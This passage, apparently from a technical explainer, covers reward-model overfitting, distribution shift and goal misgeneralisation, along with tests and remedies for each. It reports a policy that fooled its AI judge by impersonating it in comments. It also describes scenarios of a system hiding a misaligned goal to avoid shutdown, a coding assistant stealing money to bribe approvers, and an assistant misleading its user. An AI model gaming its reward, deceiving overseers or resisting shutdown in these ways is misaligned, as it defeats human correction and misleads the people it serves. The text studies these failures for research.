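| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, this gap nearly disappeared. Lack of information explains only part of the gap when there are few levels. When Cobbe and colleagues kept the number at 500, standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or adding random actions during training, still improved results on new levels.

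The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. More levels cannot make up for a network that is too weak. In CoinRun, a smaller network trained on unlimited levels solved just 90.0% of new ones, and its training success was barely higher.

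### CoinRun with a moved coin

The fresh levels in these tests also had the coin at the right end. An agent that heads for coins and one that heads for the end of the level would both have scored about 98%, so researchers could not tell from the score which goal the agent had learned.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had trained on more than six times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap between training and test performance with a similar network, so a shortage of levels is unlikely to explain this behaviour.

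Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with an agent also trained on 100,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent may have done 3.6 percentage points better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's remedy, which would look better against a weak standard agent, and they scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues.

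In an independent experiment, Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and drew training levels from a pool of nearly 100 million, and their agent still ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it was probably picking up coins by accident.

### Why more levels of the old kind cannot settle the goal

One developer might want an agent to collect coins, while another wants it to reach the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both would reward the same actions at the same moments. Their training runs would be identical and produce the same agent, whether they used 100 levels or 100 million. If the coin were then moved, that agent would fail to do what at least one of them wanted. More levels of the same kind would not prevent this failure, so it counts as distribution shift under the infinite-data test.

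Training on more levels can make the wrong goal matter more, because the agent becomes skilled enough to reach it. An agent trained on 100 levels often dies before it gets anywhere, while one trained on 100,000 reliably reaches the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation.

When the training data fit several goals, the one a policy learns depends on which patterns the network and training algorithm learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Either goal would have earned the same reward in training, where the target was both yellow and a line.

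Different parts of one system can also learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which learned to predict future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. A policy trained against an accurate reward model could likewise learn a goal that differs from what the model rewards.

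### How many exceptions are enough

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got the same benefit by placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, which taught agents to find it anywhere in a level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a false one call for different behaviour in only a share α of training levels. A policy that follows the false goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so on average

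shortfall in training ≤ α

Training never finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. Now suppose the goals conflict in a share β of levels after deployment, and following the false goal there can cost more than C. For the worst such policy,

shortfall in deployment > βC

With α at 1%, β at 90% and C at 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in use. The best CoinRun agents failed about 2% of levels for ordinary reasons, so a loss of 0.01 would be easy to overlook. The theorem proves that such a policy is possible, but not that training will produce it.

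Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-world mazes, generating new levels for every batch so that the agents could not memorise a fixed set. In two of the mazes, agents kept following the false goal until about 10% of training levels separated it from the intended one. In the third, 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped slightly. The share needed therefore varies at least tenfold between simple environments, and 2% is not a safe rule.

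A policy can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, agents earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught them, and they could use shields to destroy monsters. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, so the short-episode agents had plenty of data, but almost none of it came from situations where they had already destroyed all the monsters.

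### Language models and overfitting to prompts

Reinforcement learning can also overfit a language model to its training prompts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In some runs the reward came from checking the final answer, and in others from a weaker language model acting as a judge. With both kinds of reward, training on a random 20% of the problems made training reward rise faster than training on the full set, but reward and accuracy on held-out problems were worse. The held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems, so this result is similar to what happens when an agent trains on too few CoinRun levels.

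The gap between training and held-out reward was larger when the reward came from checking answers than when it came from the judge. However, a policy trained with the judge alone learned to fool it, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated someone in this way. Held-out reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the tricks that fooled the judge also worked on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question, but they have not established the cause. A small gap can therefore mean that the policy has learned to exploit the reward in a way that generalises, which is overoptimisation rather than overfitting to prompts.

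Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, report a different sign of overfitting when rewards come from checking answers. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on number puzzles. In a second version, they paused every ten steps to reduce the accumulated change in each weight matrix to its strongest component, rescaled to the size of the original change. Ordinary training earned much higher rewards than this version on the training puzzles but did at most marginally better on the test set.

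Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, but there is little evidence that it does harm. Overfitting should make results worse on new samples, yet the ordinary models did about as well on the test puzzles as the restricted ones. The discarded changes also contained more than memorised noise. When the researchers applied the same reduction once to a finished 7-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety benchmark and from 74.3 to 71.2 on a test of general knowledge. Most of the other models they checked also got worse.

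Goal misgeneralisation is harder to establish in language models, because it is often unclear what the feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss an InstructGPT answer that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. The model may have trained mostly on harmless questions, where being informative is the same as being helpful without causing harm. But labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the policy correctly learned a flawed reward.

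A cleaner example involves Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", although it had been told to answer once it knew all the values. More examples with two unknowns would still have fit a rule of always asking a question first.

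*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, starts to misbehave in many other areas. The model generalises too widely, whereas memorising the examples would have had a narrow effect. The comparison with CoinRun is loose, because harmful advice is bad training data and the CoinRun rewards were correct. The paper also cites an earlier finding that is closer to CoinRun, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training too.

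### Which failure matters more for alignment

There is a serious case that overfitting is not the main reason good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations. The argument starts from a difference between skills and values. Nearly every training task rewards skills such as clear reasoning and planning, so even a badly designed task teaches some of both. Agents also keep getting feedback on their mistakes after training. For example, an agent that misremembers how a piece of software works gets an error message and can try again.

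Experience after training does not correct a policy's values. If raters slightly prefer flattery to honesty, a policy that flatters fits their feedback better than an honest one, and nothing that happens to the flattering policy after training counts as a mistake by its own standard. On this view, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns already limits the damage from random errors in the data, and the serious errors are in what the feedback rewards.

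The best reply comes from the experiments with gold reward models, where policies overoptimised even though the labels were correct, and overoptimised less when there were more comparisons. Limited data can therefore give a policy a wrong objective even when the feedback has no systematic fault. A value that a policy picked up from a few accidental labels would not correct itself either, so the point about correction also applies to overfitting. The experiments show that sample size matters, but not that it matters more than faulty feedback.

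Shah et al. and Langosco et al. both emphasize distribution shift. A policy that breaks down in a new situation usually does limited damage, while one that keeps its skills can use them to bring about very bad outcomes. Developers also cannot vary everything during training. Shah et al. imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange its user's social life, which then always meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking them and even mislead its user about the risk of infection.

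Shah and colleagues worry most about a highly capable system that has a different goal from the intended one and knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. Such a system would act exactly like the intended one throughout training, so no score based only on behaviour could distinguish the two, and neither could more training of the same kind. They also describe in detail a scenario in which a coding assistant steals money to bribe people into approving its work. They call this scenario "quite implausible" as a forecast, but know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

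However, most of the evidence shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen, not that it is common. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so these are little help in estimating how often it occurs. In CoinRun, modest variety in training removed most of the problem. The CoinRun agents also learned from pixels and rewards alone, while a large language model already knows a lot about what people usually mean, which could make the intended goal easier to learn than an unintended one.

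That objection is reasonable for goals and features that developers have thought about. The CoinRun remedy worked because the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position, and because the reward stayed correct when they moved it. But a reward model may be least accurate in the rare situations that would distinguish two goals. Giving a model information about the intended task doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that task either. The sphere-visiting agent received its penalties as input and Gopher had explicit instructions, and both still pursued the wrong goal, although today's models are far more capable than either.

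Shah and colleagues propose measuring how likely this failure is by estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they vary in testing. For comparison, testing the same policies on new situations with nothing else changed would show how much performance is lost to overfitting.

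## How to tell which failure has occurred and what to do about it

With overfitting, distribution shift, or labels that measure the wrong thing, the reward can rise during training while people come to like the policy's responses less. Developers therefore need to find the cause before they pay for a fix. More labels from the same source would help if the sample was too small, but would waste money if the judges were rewarding flattery.

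### Checking the complaint itself

Sometimes a reward model's scores and people's ratings disagree because they are based on different material. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the reward model predicted larger gains for their chat assistants than crowdworkers' choices showed. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced. In the tests with people, the policies being compared had also written the earlier replies.

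When the researchers used the reward model to score the same conversations that the crowdworkers had judged, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. The model's scores also showed smaller gains for the policy, as the crowdworkers' judgments had. Rescoring the judged conversations needs no new labels, so it is a sensible first step.

### Tests on data like the training data

Comparing a reward model's training error with its error on held-out data from the same distribution shows whether it has overfit. This test can't detect errors that appear only on the policy's responses, so a model with a small gap between the two may still score those responses incorrectly.

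A learning curve shows whether the sample is too small. Developers train the same model on, for example, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of their prompts, and measure the held-out error of each version. If the error is still falling at the full size, more data from the same source should help. If it has levelled off, the remaining error comes from disagreement among judges or from the limits of the network and its training, and the curve cannot separate these. A second curve, measured on labelled responses from the optimised policy, is more relevant to failures that appear during optimisation. If that curve is flat while held-out error falls, more of the old data will not fix those failures.

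In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 40,000 and then 400,000 comparisons. Held-out accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.1%. Accuracy also rose on two data sets from other sources, from 70.3% to 73.4% on one and from 69.1% to 71.2% on the other. More data from the original source helped on unfamiliar data too, but two training sizes are too few to tell where the gains level off.

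Holding out whole judges matters most when a few people supply most of the labels. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a random split would have put the same people in both the training and test sets. Holding out judges doesn't reveal preferences that all the recruited judges share. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a reward model could have predicted the choices of unseen crowdworkers well and still predicted the researchers' choices poorly.

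Leaving one model's responses out of the training data tests whether a reward model stays accurate on a new source of responses. Accuracy can also drop because the new responses are better and therefore harder to tell apart, so a drop is hard to interpret without a control reward model trained on the new source. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs from their initial models, from best-of-n sampling and from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 74%, 70% and 67% respectively. It had trained on all three sources, so most of the drop probably reflects harder comparisons. Even with a control, the test can be too easy, because the held-out model's responses were not optimised to exploit this reward model's errors.

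### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct test is to save the policy at several points in training, generate responses to new prompts, and ask people to compare the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements of the final system, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. The test does not need many labels. If a reward model correctly ranks 70% of held-out pairs but only 60% of pairs generated by the policy, about 350 independent labels for each kind of pair give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

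Such a drop shows where the reward model is wrong but not why. To find out, developers can collect more fresh labels, add half of them to the training data and test on the other half. They can then train a second model, replacing the added fresh labels with the same number of new comparisons from the old source, and run the same test. If only the fresh labels restore accuracy, the original data lacked coverage. If both work equally well, the original sample was probably too small.

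New labels from the same judges cannot reveal errors that those judges miss. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. More labels from the same people would have supported a reward model's high scores for such responses, so fixing this fault requires judges who have the time and instructions to check the links.

An easier check is to compare a policy's scores with the range of scores in the preference data. Bai and colleagues noticed that a policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in that data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within range. Many policies from this stage of the project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had been choosing the *more harmful* reply in each pair, so the data contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, and collecting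 more labels in the same way would not have added them. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they planned to have people choose the best reply in future.

### Two reward models trained on separate halves

A split-half experiment tests for sampling error without new labels. Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of its preference data and used one of them to train a policy. The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used in training giving the higher score. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that smaller ones were less robust.

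To see what the gap measures, write the two scores for a response as

r₁ = r* + b + e₁

r₂ = r* + b + e₂

Here r* is the true reward, b is the error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors specific to each. Subtracting gives

r₁ − r₂ = e₁ − e₂

Training pushes the policy towards responses with a high r₁, and so towards those with a high e₁. The policy never receives r₂, so we have no reason to expect e₂ to rise with e₁. If developers measure both scores as gains over the starting policy, the gap between them estimates how much of the first model's gain came from its own errors.

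The shared error b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the experiment cannot detect it. Suppose the first score rises by 3.0 points, the second by 2.2 and the true reward by 1.0. The 0.8-point gap between the scores comes from errors specific to the first model, but the other 1.2 points of false gain appear in both scores. Both models might overrate long answers, for example, because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves or because both models started from similar pretrained networks. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of models may fail in the same way.

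They call the divergence overfitting, but it need not involve memorised labels, because two models could each fit their half of the comparisons sensibly and still extrapolate differently to unusual responses. The gap measures sampling error after optimisation has moved the policy towards responses where that error is large, so limited data and distribution shift both contribute. The gap also includes random differences between training runs. Training a third model on the first half with a new random seed would help to separate these from sampling error. Because each model learned from only half the comparisons, the gap probably overstates the sampling error of a model trained on all of them.

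### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues kept the preference data fixed and changed the random seeds. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed that set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each copy five times on the same task data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

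The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). But the models disagreed about responses that one of them had selected by best-of-n sampling. The selecting model scored its choices highest, models with the same pretraining seed scored them lower, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them lowest. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. The disagreement persisted in larger models, and reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty increased it.

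These differences arose because the preference pairs did not determine how to score responses outside their range, a problem called underspecification. Sampling error in the data cannot explain them, because all the models learned from the same pairs. Developers can test for underspecification by scoring the policy's responses with reward models built on different pretrained networks. New labels would be especially informative where the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the models could be wrong in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that Anthropic's two reward models shared their pretraining data, so the split-half experiment may have understated the problem.

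The same concern applies to automatic evaluators, because one trained on the reward model's own data can overrate the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on it. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimisation.

### What ensembles can correct

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistake has less influence. If the models' errors have a shared part with variance s² and independent parts with variance τ², averaging k models leaves an error variance of

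s² + τ²/k

If the error that the models share and the error specific to each model both have a variance of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 1.0 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. If the errors are also normal and independent of a true reward with variance 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average true reward of 1.25 with one model, 1.40 with five and 1.44 with unlimited models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that when the models share a bias, adding models to the ensemble makes the policy converge to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

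Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. Each model's scores had an arbitrary zero point, so they had to align the scores before taking a median or minimum. On Reddit summaries, the best-of-n choices of a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds, which requires pretraining several networks. In reinforcement learning, ensembles made overoptimisation rarer but didn't eliminate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reached more hopeful conclusions using synthetic labels instead of human ones.

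The remaining failures came from habits that all the ensemble's members wrongly rewarded, so averaging their scores did not help. After training for helpfulness against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad responses, but not uncertain enough far from the training data.

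Small edits can expose some shared errors. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to change the formatting, wordiness or tone of a preferred response while keeping its content, then checked whether its scoring lead over the rejected response changed. Pairs that were sensitive to such edits got less weight in training. On the hard questions of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, with almost no change on the easy ones. The pair weights had to be updated throughout training, because fixing them in advance gave worse results than ordinary training. *DynaCF* did not train policies against these reward models. Edits can also test only the cues that developers think of.

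### New labels and tighter limits

If the tests point to overfitting, developers can collect more or cleaner labels, stop training earlier, or limit the influence of rare labels through smoothing or pessimistic estimates. If they point to distribution shift, the most reliable remedy is to label the policy's own responses. About once a week, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies, then had crowdworkers compare the new policies' responses. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once.

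They also ran a controlled experiment with two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's data came only from their initial models' responses, while the second's was split evenly between initial models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Because the two data sets were the same size, this is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters. However, the reinforcement learning prompts came partly from each data set and so also differed, which means the experiment does not isolate the effect of response shift.

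When new labels are too expensive, developers can keep the policy closer to the data by limiting its KL divergence from the starting policy. This leaves the reward model's errors in place. It also works less well when the preference data came from other models, because staying near the starting policy then doesn't necessarily keep the policy near the data. The rule that ties the KL limit to the number of comparisons helps developers adjust the limit, but not choose its initial value.

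Another option is to restrict the prompts. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* used only prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. How much restraint a policy needs depends on the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty, training stayed stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss over each response and limiting extreme scores extended this to 950 steps. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without the penalty or the other two techniques, and the results were about as good or slightly better.

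### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance weighting tries to correct for shift without new labels, by giving more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. The expected loss under a new distribution Q equals the average under P of the loss multiplied by q/p. If the starting policy π₀ wrote both responses, the probabilities of the prompt and of the judge's choice cancel, and the weight for the current policy π is

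w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x)]

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5.

Weighting increases variance because a few comparisons with huge weights can dominate the loss. The effective number of comparisons is roughly n divided by the average of w², where w is a comparison's weight. If the logarithm of w is normally distributed and the policy is K nats from its starting point, the effective number is n·exp(−4K). With 100,000 comparisons, that is about 1,800 at one nat and less than one at five nats. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of responses that never appear in the sample.

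Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested the method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their bound on the reward model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight W, so keeping the bound constant takes about W² times as many comparisons. To control the variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014, and used a second technique to limit large ratios. This removes nearly all the variance, but also most of the correction. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model and then measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

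The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
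| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row is an average of several runs. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% in a test where the language model GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate run with the smallest model, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Since the flattened weights were nearly equal, part of the remaining gain could come from replacing the reward model with one that has different random errors. Retraining with exactly equal weights would test this explanation.

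*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal states to adapt the reward model as the policy changes. Its example of overoptimisation is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

### A remedy for both failures

Hidden-state regularisation aims to preserve what the reward model's network learned in pretraining. A new reward model has a randomly initialised output layer, and training it can distort the network's internal representations, or hidden states. Yang and colleagues kept the original layer that predicts text alongside the new one that outputs a score, and trained both on the same hidden states with the loss

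L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and α sets the regularisation strength. In the simplest and most stable version, L_text falls as the network gives the preferred response a higher probability. The method needs only one reward model and no extra data.

| Training pairs | Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
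| 40,000 | Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Regularisation improved held-out accuracy by 2.7 points with the small data set and 1.1 with the large one, as one would expect of a remedy for overfitting. It also helped with distribution shift, improving accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a data set from another source, by 8.4 and 6.4 points. On both outside data sets, the regularised model trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary one trained on 400,000. Label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfidence, did not help consistently.

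The regularised model also did better under optimisation. With 7-billion-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with regularisation and 0.5 without. Under PPO, the gold scores of the other methods began to fall early, while the regularised model's kept rising. The regularised model also performed well when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. No people judged these policies. The gold model also appears to have started from the same Mistral network as the 7-billion-parameter proxies, which may have favoured a method that preserves that network's features.

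### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Developers could avoid some of this work if a benchmark predicted which reward model would train the best policy. Malik and colleagues found that how well RewardBench 2 predicts performance depends on how developers use the reward model. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The researchers also used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models. Once a reward model's score was decent, a higher one made little difference, and models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies performed much worse when they and the reward model came from different starting models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy, even if its benchmark score was high.

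The contrast between best-of-16 sampling and PPO makes sense if distribution shift is the main obstacle. Best-of-16 sampling moves at most 1.8 nats from the starting policy, so the reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses still matters a lot. PPO can move much further, to responses that no fixed benchmark contains.

Other results also show that a high benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually produced poor policies, but the top-scoring model did not necessarily produce the best one. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.0, close to the 95.2 of its 72-billion-parameter model, but policies trained with the smaller model tended to raise their reward by making responses longer. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgements and have similar benchmark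 scores. Reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative one between RewardBench scores and results among top models. One reason is that accuracy counts every ranking error equally, even though some don't harm the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that account for this, which usually predict performance better, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much higher correlation for its own benchmark than for others, in tests that include PPO.

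A benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but not for choosing among good ones. To choose, developers can briefly train a policy against each leading candidate and have people compare the policies' responses. The table lists possible findings from these runs and the earlier tests, with a likely cause and remedy for each.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
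| The score gain shrinks on the conversations people judged | Rescore those conversations | Training and evaluation used different inputs | Train on realistic conversations |
| Held-out loss rises as training loss falls | Compare checkpoints | Overfitting | Stop earlier, regularise or clean the labels |
| Held-out error is still falling at full sample size | Learning curve | Too little data | Label more prompts |
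| Accuracy drops on new judges | Hold out whole judges | Too few or too similar judges | Recruit more varied judges |
| Scores from two half-data models part | Split-half experiment | Sampling error that optimisation exploits | More data, an ensemble or less optimisation |
| Models with equal held-out accuracy disagree on policy outputs | Change the pretraining seed or network | Preference data do not settle the scores | Label the disputed responses; use a varied ensemble |
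| All reward models approve, but people do not | Fresh labels and surface edits | Shared shortcut or poor coverage | Label policy outputs; reweight or regularise |
| Judges and reward model agree, but users complain | Careful checks by other judges | Labels measure the wrong thing | Change the instructions or the feedback |
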